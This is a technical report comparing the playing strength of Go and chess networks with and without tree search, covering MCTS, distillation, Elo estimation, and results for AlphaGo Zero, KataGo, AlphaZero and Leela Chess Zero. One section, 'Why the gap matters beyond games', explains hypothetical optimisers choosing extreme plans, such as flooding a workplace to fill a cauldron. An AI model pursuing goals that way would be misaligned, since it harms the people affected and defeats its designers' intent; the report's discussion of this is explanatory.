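# How Much Strength Search Adds to the Raw Policy Network in Go and Chess Programs

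## How a network and a tree search choose a move together

The strongest Go programs, and several of the strongest chess programs, choose their moves with a neural network and a tree search. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015, combined a tree search with one network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, used a single network for both jobs and learned only from games against itself. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaZero applied this design to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Two open-source programs, KataGo for Go and Leela Chess Zero for chess, also use it. The single network takes a position and returns, in one evaluation, a probability for every legal move and an estimate of who will win. A program could immediately play the most probable move, but it normally first evaluates hundreds or thousands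 of positions that might arise later in the game.

The same network can play with or without search, so games between the two versions can measure how much strength search adds. The search gap is the difference between their ratings, in rating points. It is easy to misread because the network learned its move probabilities from the results of earlier searches, so much of its skill comes from search even when it plays without it.

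### A shared body with two heads

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which uses a single network. The network's input is the arrangement of stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus whose turn it is. A deep stack of layers, called the body, turns this input into an internal representation, which feeds two short stacks called heads. The policy head outputs 362 probabilities, one for each point of the 19×19 board and one for passing. The value head outputs a number between -1 and 1, where 1 means a certain win for the player to move.

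Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to predict moves and another to evaluate positions, while AlphaGo Zero merged the two (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). To measure the effect of merging, Silver and colleagues trained merged and separate versions on the same two million games. Merging made the move predictions slightly less accurate but improved the value estimates, and it added around 600 points of playing strength. They attributed part of the gain to the merged network needing less computation, and more of it to the network's shared body having to serve both outputs.

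Leela Chess Zero now uses a different network body, a transformer, which *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes. Transformers are the type of network behind language models, and this one takes the 64 squares of the board as 64 separate inputs. The policy head scores pairs of squares, one where a piece starts and one where it lands. The value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Counting these outcomes as 1, 0 and -1 and averaging them, weighted by their probabilities, gives a single value, the quantity AlphaZero's value head outputs directly.

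### One simulation, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree whose root is the current board position and branches are moves. A simulation is one pass down the tree that adds and evaluates one position. The terms "visits", "playouts" and "nodes", used elsewhere, mean nearly the same thing. The search budget is the number of simulations or the amount of time allowed for a move. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers: the probability P from the policy head, the count N of simulations through that move, and the average Q of the values found in those simulations.

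A simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + N(move))

Here N(parent) is the visit count of the position where the move is chosen, and c is a constant that sets the weight given to exploration. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well so far, and the other term favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits. This second term shrinks each time the move is visited and grows slowly when other moves are visited. The same rule applies on the opponent's turns, with values taken from the opponent's side.

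The walk ends at a position that the tree does not yet contain. The program adds it (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). The policy output supplies P for each move available there. The program then passes the value output back up the path. Each move along the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average of all the values found below it, with the sign reversed at alternate levels because one player's gain is the other's loss. The term "Monte Carlo" is left over from older programs, which finished each simulation with a fast random game. AlphaGo Zero uses the value output instead.

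Conventional chess engines use minimax instead of averaging. Minimax sets a position's value to its value after the best reply, so a single badly wrong evaluation can reach the root. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) argues that averaging lets the network's errors partly cancel over a large subtree.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the root move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value (Q). A single overly high evaluation can give a move the highest Q, but a move has to maintain a high average to collect most of the visits in a long search.

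### A search that reverses the policy head's choice

Suppose the policy head gives move A a probability of 0.80 and move B 0.15. (The remaining 0.05 belongs to moves that the example leaves out.) The value head returns 0.1 for the position after A and 0.4 for the position after B, both from the side of the player choosing. To keep the arithmetic clean, every later evaluation below A also returns 0.1, and every one below B returns 0.4. Set c to 1.5, let Q be 0 for a move without visits, and start the parent's count at 1 for the evaluation of the root itself. The first ten simulations then go like this:

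| Simulation | Visits to A so far | Score of A | Visits to B so far | Score of B | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.200 | 0 | 0.225 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0.949 | 0 | 0.318 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 0.793 | 0 | 0.390 | A |
| 4 | 3 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.450 | A |
| 5 | 4 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.503 | A |
| 6 | 5 | 0.590 | 0 | 0.551 | A |
| 7 | 6 | 0.554 | 0 | 0.595 | B |
| 8 | 6 | 0.585 | 1 | 0.718 | B |
| 9 | 6 | 0.614 | 2 | 0.625 | B |
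| 10 | 6 | 0.642 | 3 | 0.578 | A |

The first six simulations go to A because of its high prior. The seventh goes to B, and from then on the choice depends on whether B's better average outweighs A's larger exploration term. After 20 simulations, A still leads by 12 visits to 8. The counts are first equal after 38 simulations, and B leads permanently from simulation 43. After 100 simulations, B has 65 visits and A has 35, so the program plays B, even though its policy head gave B less than a fifth of A's probability.

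The program's choice depends on how many simulations it runs. After 30 simulations it would have played A, by 16 visits to 14, even though B's average had been four times A's since the seventh simulation. A low prior from the policy head can delay a good move much longer. If B's prior were 0.01 instead of 0.15, B would get its first visit at simulation 166.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the selection rule is really computing. The shares of the visits approximate the distribution y over moves that maximizes

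q · y − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the average value a player would get by choosing moves according to y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y departs from the policy head's probabilities P, and λ sets how much that departure counts against y. With k moves and N simulations, λ equals c√N / (k + N). In the example it is 0.5 after one simulation, 0.15 after 100 and 0.04 after 1,600. The exact optimum gives B 65 percent after 100 simulations, the same as the visit count, and about 90 percent after 1,600. So search begins close to the policy head and moves toward the value estimates as the number of simulations grows. Visit counts also lag behind the value estimates, as they did at 30 simulations in the example. Grill and colleagues give this as one reason AlphaZero's search does poorly when simulations are few compared with the number of legal moves.

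The search improves the move only if the values are accurate enough, as *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains. If B actually loses but the value head wrongly returns 0.4 for every position searched below it, the same 100 simulations replace a sound move with a losing one.

### Three ways to play from one network

Raw policy play takes the least computation. The program evaluates the position once and plays the policy head's most probable move, which is A in the example. One-move value play ignores the policy head. The program tries each legal move in turn, runs the value head on the resulting position, and plays the move it rates worst for the opponent, here B. Full search is the procedure described above, and it plays A or B depending on the budget.

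Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero in all three ways, with 400 simulations for the full search. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so the three methods require about 1, 30 and 400 evaluations per move. Ruoss and colleagues class one-move value play as play without search. That depends on the definition of search, since the program generates and compares every successor position, which amounts to a search one move deep. In this report, the search gap is always measured from raw policy play.

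The example makes one-move value play look better than it is. Because the values never change, one-move value play finds B immediately and full search cannot improve on that choice. In a real game, the position after B may look good only until the opponent plays the best reply. Deeper simulations reach that reply and lower B's average value, while one-move value play depends on the value head's estimate already reflecting that reply.

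The policy and value heads of the same network sometimes disagree. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected thousands of chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer of Leela's network ranks the winning move first but the final policy output does not. In 97 percent of these puzzles, the value head rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after the policy head's choice.

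### Why the policy head learns to imitate the search

AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned from no human games. In each round of training the current best network played 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for every move. The program stored each position s together with π, the shares of the visits that the search gave to each move, and z, the final result of the game: 1 if the player to move in that position went on to win, -1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

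loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error between the value head's output v and the actual result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's visit shares π and the policy head's probabilities p, which is smallest when p equals π. The third penalizes large weights. Its constant c is 0.0001 and is unrelated to the c in the selection rule.

In the two-move example, the target for the policy head is 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. The current output of 0.80 and 0.15 has a cross-entropy of 1.31 against that target, and a perfect match would lower it to 0.65. If training reaches that match, raw policy play chooses B without any search, and the next search from the same position starts out favoring B. With the same values, that search would give B about 88 of 100 visits, and these visit shares would become the new target. The policy head gradually learns to reproduce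 in one evaluation what a slower player finds by searching. Training a network this way is called distillation.

A game's result is a single number that doesn't show which moves decided the game. The policy network is therefore trained to match the search, which gives a full set of move preferences for every position. Silver and colleagues found that the moves the search prefers are usually much stronger than the raw network's. They describe the training loop as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between improving a way of playing and estimating how well it does. The search improves the play, and the results of games played with search provide the estimate.

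The loop needs some randomness, or the search would rarely visit moves with a low prior and they could never enter the target. During self-play the program mixed random noise into the root probabilities, at a weight of one quarter, and for the first 30 moves of each game it chose its move at random in proportion to the visits. A new network began generating the games only if it won more than 55 percent of a 400-game match against the previous best. AlphaZero dropped that test, updated one network continuously, and cut the search to 800 simulations per move. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Leela's released network was trained on the same two targets, visit counts for the policy head and game results for the value head, but by supervised learning on games from AlphaZero-style self-play.

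These programs use search during training, to produce the targets the network is trained on, and again during play, to pick moves. Raw policy play removes only the play-time search. The search gap therefore measures how much strength search still adds after the network has learned what it could from millions of earlier searches.

### Measuring the gap in Elo points

Researchers report the gap on the Elo scale, which chess players have long used for rating each other. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the formula predicts

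expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64 percent, and 500 points means about 95 percent. At 2,000 points the figure is 99.999 percent: the weaker player can expect one point from 100,000 games. (The AlphaGo Zero paper prints the formula with the natural exponential in place of the power of ten, but its own gloss, that 200 points correspond to a 75 percent chance of winning, fits only the version above.)

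Playing 100,000 games to settle one rating is impractical, so a very large gap, such as the roughly 2,100 points that Silver and colleagues reported for AlphaGo Zero, has to be estimated using opponents of intermediate strength. A statistical program fits all the ratings together, assuming that leads add up: if X is 500 points above Y and Y is 500 above Z, then X should score against Z like a player 1,000 points stronger. That assumption is less reliable when the programs playing each other are closely related. Silver and colleagues added AlphaGo's matches against the human professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to their data because self-play bias otherwise made the ratings unrealistically high.

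Ratings from different pools of players cannot be compared. The largest chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained, which plays without search, earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but 2299 against bots. They suggest that humans resign lost positions which bots play on, that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups meet too rarely for their ratings to be comparable. The difference of almost 600 points is larger than many of the effects one might want to measure. The rating gap between a network with search and the same network without it is therefore meaningful only if both were rated in the same pool. Even then, a gap in chess is not equivalent to the same gap in Go, because strong chess players draw so often that the scale is compressed, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues point out.

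### Why the gap matters beyond games

Some arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume a system with the same two parts, a search that generates candidate plans and an evaluation that scores them. The Alignment Forum's entry on *edge instantiation* describes a hypothesized problem with such systems. For most goals that people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of what is possible and no longer resembles what they had in mind. When Bill Hibbard suggested training an AI to make humans smile, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the best-scoring plan would be to fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. In another example, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace because, at some stage of its planning, flooding scored higher than pouring in four buckets and stopping. The argument applies to any system with a stage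 that ranks options and takes the top one. MCTS with a value head is such a stage, and Go and chess are among the few domains where researchers can switch it off, keep the same network, and measure how much ability is lost. A large loss would support the picture of capable systems as searches over an explicit evaluation, at least for games, while a small one would suggest that a trained network can do without the search. Neither result would show whether future systems will be built this way.

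## Go: AlphaGo Zero and KataGo with and without search

Go programs lose a lot of strength without search. In 2017, Silver and colleagues entered the fully trained AlphaGo Zero network in a tournament twice, once with search and once using only its raw policy. It was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, a difference of 2,130 points. The earlier AlphaGo versions that had beaten Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and a series of top professionals online all had ratings between those two.

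KataGo provides a second estimate, at several search budgets, through a longer chain of comparisons. In both programs, search appears to add about 2,000 Elo points once it runs to a few thousand simulations, though the exact figures are less certain than they look.

### The AlphaGo Zero tournament

The tournament used the larger of the two AlphaGo Zero networks, which had 40 residual blocks (small groups of layers with a shortcut that adds each block's input to its output) and had trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. Every program had five seconds per move, but they ran on very different hardware. TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks, and GPUs are graphics processors.

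| Player | Hardware | Rating | Lead over the player above | Expected score against that player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, raw policy play | one evaluation per move | 3,055 | | |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 89 | 63% |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 595 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Master (won 60 of 60 online games, 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% |
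| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 327 | 87% |

In the first two rows, a single evaluation of the new network came within 89 points of a program that searched for five seconds on 176 GPUs.

During training, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds. At that rate, the five-second search that added 2,130 points would have run 20,000 simulations. There may have been fewer, because the 40-block network is twice as deep as the one in the shorter run.

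By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind wins an average of about one game in 211,000. In a 150-move game, the searching side uses more than six minutes of thinking time, so playing enough games to expect one win by the raw network would take around two and a half years of continuous play on one machine. A shorter match gives only a lower bound on the gap. A score of 100–0 would show, at 95 percent confidence, that the gap exceeds about 600 points, but a true gap of either 1,200 or 3,000 points would probably produce that score.

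Some of the rating gaps between the intermediate players are better supported than others. A separate 100-game match provides a good check on the top gap, between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master. Zero won 89–11 with two hours for each side, which corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo points. This is close to the tournament's 327, despite the much longer thinking time.

The rating difference between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master is the least certain. At 1,119 points, AlphaGo Lee should win about one game in 630, so most short matches between the two would end without a win for Lee, and the fitted difference would then depend partly on the rating program's assumptions. The smaller AlphaGo Zero network beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training, which confirms that the gap is large but does not establish its size. An error of a few hundred points in the total would not be surprising, but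 one big enough to make the gap small would contradict several of these results.

### The same comparison in the 2016 program

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, rated versions of the original AlphaGo with parts removed, each running on a single machine with five seconds per move. The AlphaGo Zero tournament later reused this rating scale for the older programs, so the ratings of the two generations can be compared.

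The 2016 policy network, trained to predict the moves of strong human players, rated 1,517 on its own. The full program rated 2,890, a gap of 1,373 points. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it scored each new position in its search by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast game played out to the end by a much simpler policy. Without rollouts, its search was closer to AlphaGo Zero's, and the program rated 2,177, only 660 points above the policy network alone.

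Between the two generations, raw play improved by 1,538 points and single-machine play with search improved by 2,295, so the gap widened by 757 points. Other things changed too, including the hardware, the training method and the accuracy of the value estimates, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of a better policy network. It does show that search does not necessarily add less strength as the network improves.

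In 2016, search guided by the value network added little strength without a good policy network to narrow down the moves. When the team replaced the policy network's probabilities with those of a crude pattern-based policy and kept the value network, the program rated 1,655, only 138 points above the policy network playing without search.

The 2016 results also provide a rare test of Elo ratings for a network playing without search, and the ratings overpredicted its scores against two programs. The policy network was rated 1,517, which was 219 points above Pachi, an older program that searches using rollouts. That lead corresponds to an expected score of 78 percent, but the network scored 55 percent in their games. Against Fuego, a similar program, the expected score was 89 percent and the actual score was 65 percent. These discrepancies are equivalent to around 200 Elo points. A single rating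 therefore did not capture how the network fared against different kinds of opponents, and ratings of raw networks in other tournaments could easily be off by as much.

### KataGo's strength by search budget

The most detailed estimates of KataGo's strength come from a paper about attacks on it, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). To estimate how strong KataGo was against ordinary opponents, Wang, Gleave and colleagues placed it on the scale of goratings.org, a site that rates professional players. The network they used also had 40 blocks and was the strongest confidently rated one available at the time of their experiments.

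| Search budget per move | Estimated rating | Gain over raw play | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,738 | | |
| 8 playouts | 3,063 | 325 | 108 |
| 512 playouts | 4,500 | 1,762 | 240 |

The top human on the site was rated 3,845. By these estimates, the network ranks among the world's top 500 players with eight playouts, and with more than 128 it plays better than any human.

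The first row is the anchor for the others, and Wang and colleagues reached it by working down from a program that had played professionals:

1. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero for Go, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, using 80,000 visits per move. Wang and colleagues assumed that it would beat the best human at least 90 percent of the time and placed it 400 points above that player, at 4,245.
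2. ELF's final network was about 150 points stronger than the prototype that played those games, which gives 4,395.
3. An early KataGo network was slightly stronger than ELF's final one. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported 239 wins in 400 games with 1,600 playouts on each side, a lead of 69 points, give or take 36. Wang and colleagues treated the two as equal and assumed that they would remain so at 80,000 visits.
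4. Cutting the early KataGo network from 80,000 visits to 1,600 costs it about 834 points, by extrapolation from a curve of strength against visits. That leaves it at 3,561.
5. The newer network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against a network comparable to the early one that used 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues converted that score into a deficit of 823 points, which brings the rating down to 2,738.

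Only the last step involves games by a network without search, and it is measured better than the steps above it. With 27 wins, sampling error alone means the deficit could be anywhere from about 760 to 900 points.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, at the usual confidence level, a 20–0 record shows only that the win rate is at least 83 percent, which is a lead of about 280 Elo points rather than 400. ELF's opponents were ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th, so the record is weaker evidence of its lead over the very best player. But ELF lost no games, so its real lead could be much larger than 400 points.

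The extrapolation in step 4 matters more, since it accounts for half of the total distance. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits is about 5.6 doublings, so a gain of 834 points is roughly 150 per doubling. If the true figure at such large budgets were 100, the early network would lose only 564 points when cut from 80,000 visits to 1,600, and the estimate for raw play would rise from 2,738 to about 3,010.

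Wang and colleagues took the curve from games among KataGo networks, so the self-play bias described earlier may affect it. Long-running rating lists have a related problem, which is that their ratings can drift over time. In *CGOS source on github*, an exchange about a server where Go programs play each other, Yamashita and Coulom (2021) discussed two entries for the program Crazy Stone that used the same network and hardware. Coulom concluded that the list had drifted by about 450 points in three years.

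The 2,738 estimate may be too low. Wang and colleagues compare it with AlphaGo Zero's 3,055 as a sanity check, and they expect recent KataGo networks to be stronger than AlphaGo Zero's, if anything, but their estimate is 317 points lower. The two scales are only loosely comparable, but both start from human ratings, and a flatter curve at high visit counts would remove most of the difference.

These doubts affect the search gap less, because the gains of 325 and 1,762 points do not depend on where the scale starts. The gains also fit AlphaGo Zero reasonably well. If KataGo kept gaining 150 points per doubling beyond 512 playouts, its gap would reach AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points at roughly 2,800 playouts. AlphaGo Zero probably used several times that many in its five seconds, so it seems that either KataGo gains somewhat more from the same amount of search or its ratings exaggerate differences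 in strength somewhat more.

### Points per doubling

In Wang and colleagues' figures, KataGo gains about 108 rating points per doubling over the first eight playouts and 240 per doubling from 8 to 512. They use about 150 per doubling to extrapolate to 80,000. They nevertheless describe the rating as growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the visit count, which would make the gain per doubling roughly constant.

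The slow start fits the worked example above, in which the better move needed 43 simulations to take a permanent lead. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020), which assesses a network's strength from its own outputs, also notes that the search needs a number of simulations before it balances exploration and exploitation.

The slower growth at the top comes from the older network and the 240 from the newer one, so the slowdown may reflect diminishing returns or just a difference in how the two numbers were obtained. Either way, a single figure for "Elo per doubling" in Go can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on where along the curve it is applied.

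### Whether better networks close the gap

Wang and colleagues plotted rating against visits for KataGo networks of different strengths. The curves had similar shapes but different heights, so a stronger network gained about as much from extra search as a weaker one. If that holds down to a single visit, a better network raises the ratings of raw and searched play by the same amount. Without search, it would lose to its own searching version as often as a worse network does.

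Better networks let a program reach a given strength with less search. In the estimates above, the newer KataGo network with 512 playouts rates about 940 points higher than the early one with 1,600 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a project website by the same research group, describes a Go program the group trained with a vision transformer, a type of network designed for images, in place of KataGo's convolutional one. This weaker network needed 32,768 visits to reach an estimated rating of 3,877, about the level of the strongest professionals. That is some 250 times as many visits as KataGo, which passes that rating at around 128.

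A perfect network would need no search, so the gap has to close eventually. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* looked for signs of this by comparing the policy head's probabilities with the search's distribution after 100,000 visits. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was smaller for a late 40-block KataGo network than for an early 20-block one, so the later network had less left to learn from search in a typical position. But its largest divergences were more extreme. This could explain how the gap persists while the average disagreement shrinks, since one bad move in a rare position can lose an otherwise well-played game.

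In May 2024, after these measurements, the KataGo project released its first 28-block network. It expected the 28-block series to be by far its strongest for a given number of visits. Wu's tests included Leela Zero, the open-source replication of AlphaGo Zero, but only at 1,600 visits, so they don't measure how much search adds to its strength.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested a recent 18-block network with and without search on endgame puzzles instead of full games. In these puzzles most of the board is settled and only a few small regions remain, so an exact solver can find every optimal move. They counted any optimal move as correct, averaged the results over five runs, and repeated the tests with a much weaker 6-block network.

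| Puzzle set | Weak network, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems from a book on Go mathematics | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| The same 22, with regions clearly separated | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 positions from perfectly played endgames | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 simpler endgames | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

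In the first three sets, 100 visits removed a larger share of the strong network's errors than of the weak network's. In the 126 endgame positions, for example, the strong network's error rate fell from 5.7 to 1.7 percent, a drop of 70 percent, while the weak network's fell by a quarter. The hardest sets contain 22 problems each, and puzzles decided by half a point are not typical of whole games. Still, like the parallel curves, these results indicate that the better network gains at least as much from a small search.

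With 102,400 visits, the weak network solved about 60 percent of the hard problems, roughly what the strong network achieved in a single evaluation. As search increased, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined.

A better network is often slower, so under a time limit the program searches less. Comparisons at a fixed visit count don't show this effect. In the 2016 AlphaGo experiments, Silver and colleagues tested a larger policy network that also averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69 percent of games against AlphaGo's standard policy network. When each network guided AlphaGo's search, the larger one won 5 percent, because each evaluation took 55 milliseconds, compared with 5 for the standard network.

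The policy network that plays best without search is not always the best one to guide a search. The AlphaGo team trained a second policy network by reinforcement learning, adjusting it to win games against earlier versions of itself. Without search, it beat the network trained on human moves in more than 80 percent of games. Yet AlphaGo played better when the human-trained network guided its search. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a diverse set of promising moves, while the second network had learned to concentrate on a single best one. A gap measured on a network trained to guide search may therefore overstate how much strength a network trained for raw play would lose without search.

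### How strong raw play is in human terms

Go players have used networks without search as opponents since before AlphaGo. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network to predict expert moves. Without search, it beat GnuGo, a traditional program at the level of a moderate amateur, in 97 percent of games, and it matched a state-of-the-art tree search that simulated a million positions per move. Results against some search programs could be much worse. Silver and colleagues reported that the previous best network trained only on expert moves won 11 percent of its games against Pachi.

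The reinforcement-learning network of 2016 won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program running 100,000 simulations per move and ranked 2 amateur dan on KGS, an online Go server. An 85 percent score implies a lead of about 300 Elo points, and one dan is roughly 230, so the network played at about 3 dan. The network picked each move at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigned. Always playing the most probable move, as raw policy play does here, might have given a different result.

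AlphaGo Zero's raw network was rated 3,055, which is 147 points above the 2,908 of Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion. That gap implies an expected score of 70 percent against him. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol suggests that Lee was about 240 points weaker than that program, which puts him near 3,500. Against him, the raw network's expected score would be around 7 percent.

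These comparisons depend on very few human games. The link to Fan Hui comes from ten games, five formal and five informal, of which AlphaGo won eight, and the link to Lee Sedol comes from five. The thinking times in these games also differed from the tournament's five seconds. Calling the raw network professional strength is fair, but the data are too limited to rank it against particular professionals.

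The evidence for KataGo is more direct, because people have played it online with search turned off. Three KGS accounts running a slightly older network without search ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th. The European Go Federation ranked three humans near them on KGS 39th, 16th and 78th in Europe. Wang and colleagues point out that people play less seriously online and that some may cheat by using an AI, which would inflate the human ranks. Humans can also play a bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses, which would lower its rank.

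One passage of the paper describes the raw network as competitive with top professionals, and another describes it as a weak professional. The paper's Elo estimate of 2,738 supports only the second description. That rating would put the network 1,107 points behind the world's best player, against whom it could expect to win about one game in 590. Even if the estimate is 300 points too low, the network would win about one game in 100.

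## Chess: AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search

Search adds several hundred Elo points to strong chess networks. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero with 400 simulations per move had an Elo rating 693 points higher than its raw policy network. The gap for Leela Chess Zero was 566 points. Picking the move whose resulting position the value network scored highest closed less than a third of the gap for either program, so most of the gain came from searching more than one move ahead.

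The chess programs had much smaller search budgets than AlphaGo Zero, and draws and the choice of opponents also affect the ratings. So although both gaps are about a third of AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 points, this does not show that search matters only a third as much in chess as in Go.

### Three ways of playing in one tournament

The tournament had eleven players: three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela, two settings of the conventional engine Stockfish, and three networks that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations. Every pair played 400 games, 22,000 in total, from positions in a standard encyclopedia of openings. The team then calculated all the ratings together using a program called BayesElo. This method determines only the differences between ratings, so the team set its largest network's rating to 2,299, which it had earned against bots on the chess site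 Lichess, and placed the other players relative to it.

AlphaZero used a 2020 network trained on 44 million games. Leela used T82, the largest network its project officially supported at the time.

| Program | Raw policy play | One-move value play | 400 simulations | Gain from one-move value play | Further gain from search | Search gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 | 215 | 478 | 693 |
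| Leela (T82) | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 | 126 | 440 | 566 |

One-move value play accounts for 31 percent of AlphaZero's gap and 22 percent of Leela's.

The gaps in chess are small enough to measure in direct play, unlike the gap in Go. The Elo formula predicts that in 400 games against the version with search, AlphaZero's raw policy would score about 7 points and Leela's about 15. Those scores are small samples, but the Elo fit also uses each version's games against nine other players.

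The raw policy of Leela's newer network rates 515 points above AlphaZero's, which is three quarters of what AlphaZero gains from searching with 400 simulations. Against AlphaZero with 400 simulations, Leela's expected score is 26 percent in raw policy play and 43 percent in one-move value play.

The three methods also differ in how long they take. Ruoss and colleagues timed them on 1,000 opening positions, using a single TPU:

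| Program | Raw policy play | One-move value play | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 4.5 ms | 127.1 ms | 293.1 ms |
| Leela (T82) | 4.3 ms | 116.8 ms | 116.1 ms |

With this test code, Leela's full search added the further 440 points without taking longer than one-move value play, although it ran more than ten times as many simulations as there are legal moves in a typical position. The code for value play evaluated the moves one after another. Leela's engine normally sends positions to the hardware in batches, which probably explains its speed here.

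### What one-move value play adds

One move of lookahead matters more on puzzles than in games. The puzzles come from Lichess, and a program solves one only if it finds every move of the winning sequence. AlphaZero solved 61.0 percent with raw policy play, 82.1 percent with one-move value play and 95.8 percent with 400 simulations. The switch from policy play to value play accounted for about 60 percent of the total improvement, twice its share of the rating gap. Leela came second to Stockfish at every difficulty level, ahead of AlphaZero.

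One likely reason is that a puzzle often depends on a single surprising move. The policy head may rank that move too low, while the value head rates the position after it as winning. Even when the policy head is wrong, it tends to rank the right move near the top. *Beyond Search-Imitation* examined 6,840 puzzle positions where the raw policy of Leela's released network chose a wrong move, and in 71 percent of them the right move was its second choice. In a whole game, by contrast, the program has to avoid serious mistakes for dozens of moves, and the consequences of some mistakes appear only several moves later.

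In *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), the Leela Chess Zero project tested a range of its networks on 1,000 difficult Lichess puzzles, rated between 2200 and 2800. One-move value play was typically about 150 Elo points stronger than raw policy play, but considerably slower.

That estimate comes from puzzles, which are an unreliable guide to strength in games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* trained Leela's network further on puzzle solutions alone. The network's accuracy on 100,000 new puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 percent, but its rating without search fell by 258 points. The retrained network scored 22 percent against the original.

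Newer results from games suggest a gain of less than 150 points. Monroe and colleagues ran a tournament without search between five networks, with each pair playing 200 games. Three of the networks came from Ruoss and colleagues. The other two were Leela networks of almost equal size, one a Chessformer, the transformer design that Leela now uses, and the other convolutional, the older design that AlphaZero uses.

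| Network | Method | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Raw policy play | 2,374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer | One-move value play | 2,466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Convolutional | Raw policy play | 2,096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Convolutional | One-move value play | 2,168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

Value play added 92 points for the Chessformer and 72 for the convolutional network. If the rating errors are independent, each gain is uncertain by about 50 points either way. Both gains are therefore compatible with the 126 points that Ruoss and colleagues found for Leela, but not with AlphaZero's 215.

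The gain takes a lot of computation. Monroe and colleagues count 20 evaluations per move for value play, which they call a conservative estimate of the number of legal moves. With 30 legal moves, the Chessformer would need 228 billion operations instead of 152 billion. Changing the network added much more strength than value play did. The Chessformer's raw policy rates 206 points above the convolutional network's value play and uses about a thirtieth of the computation.

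This tournament has the strongest raw-network play of any published result discussed here, but no entry used search, so it does not measure how much strength search adds to either network.

### Whether T82 is a transformer

T82 is a transformer, although Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* download page lists it with 768 "filters" and 15 "blocks", terms that normally describe convolutional networks. Ruoss and colleagues, who cite that page, note that some details of T82's architecture were not public.

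In a convolutional network, each layer combines information from neighboring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1. A transformer has attention heads, which can pass information between any two squares in one layer.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) worked directly with T82's weights. They describe the network as having 15 transformer layers with 24 attention heads each, and Sandmann and colleagues, who studied the same network, give the same description. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues changed the output of individual heads to see how this affected the chosen move. They could not have done this with a purely convolutional network, which has no attention heads.

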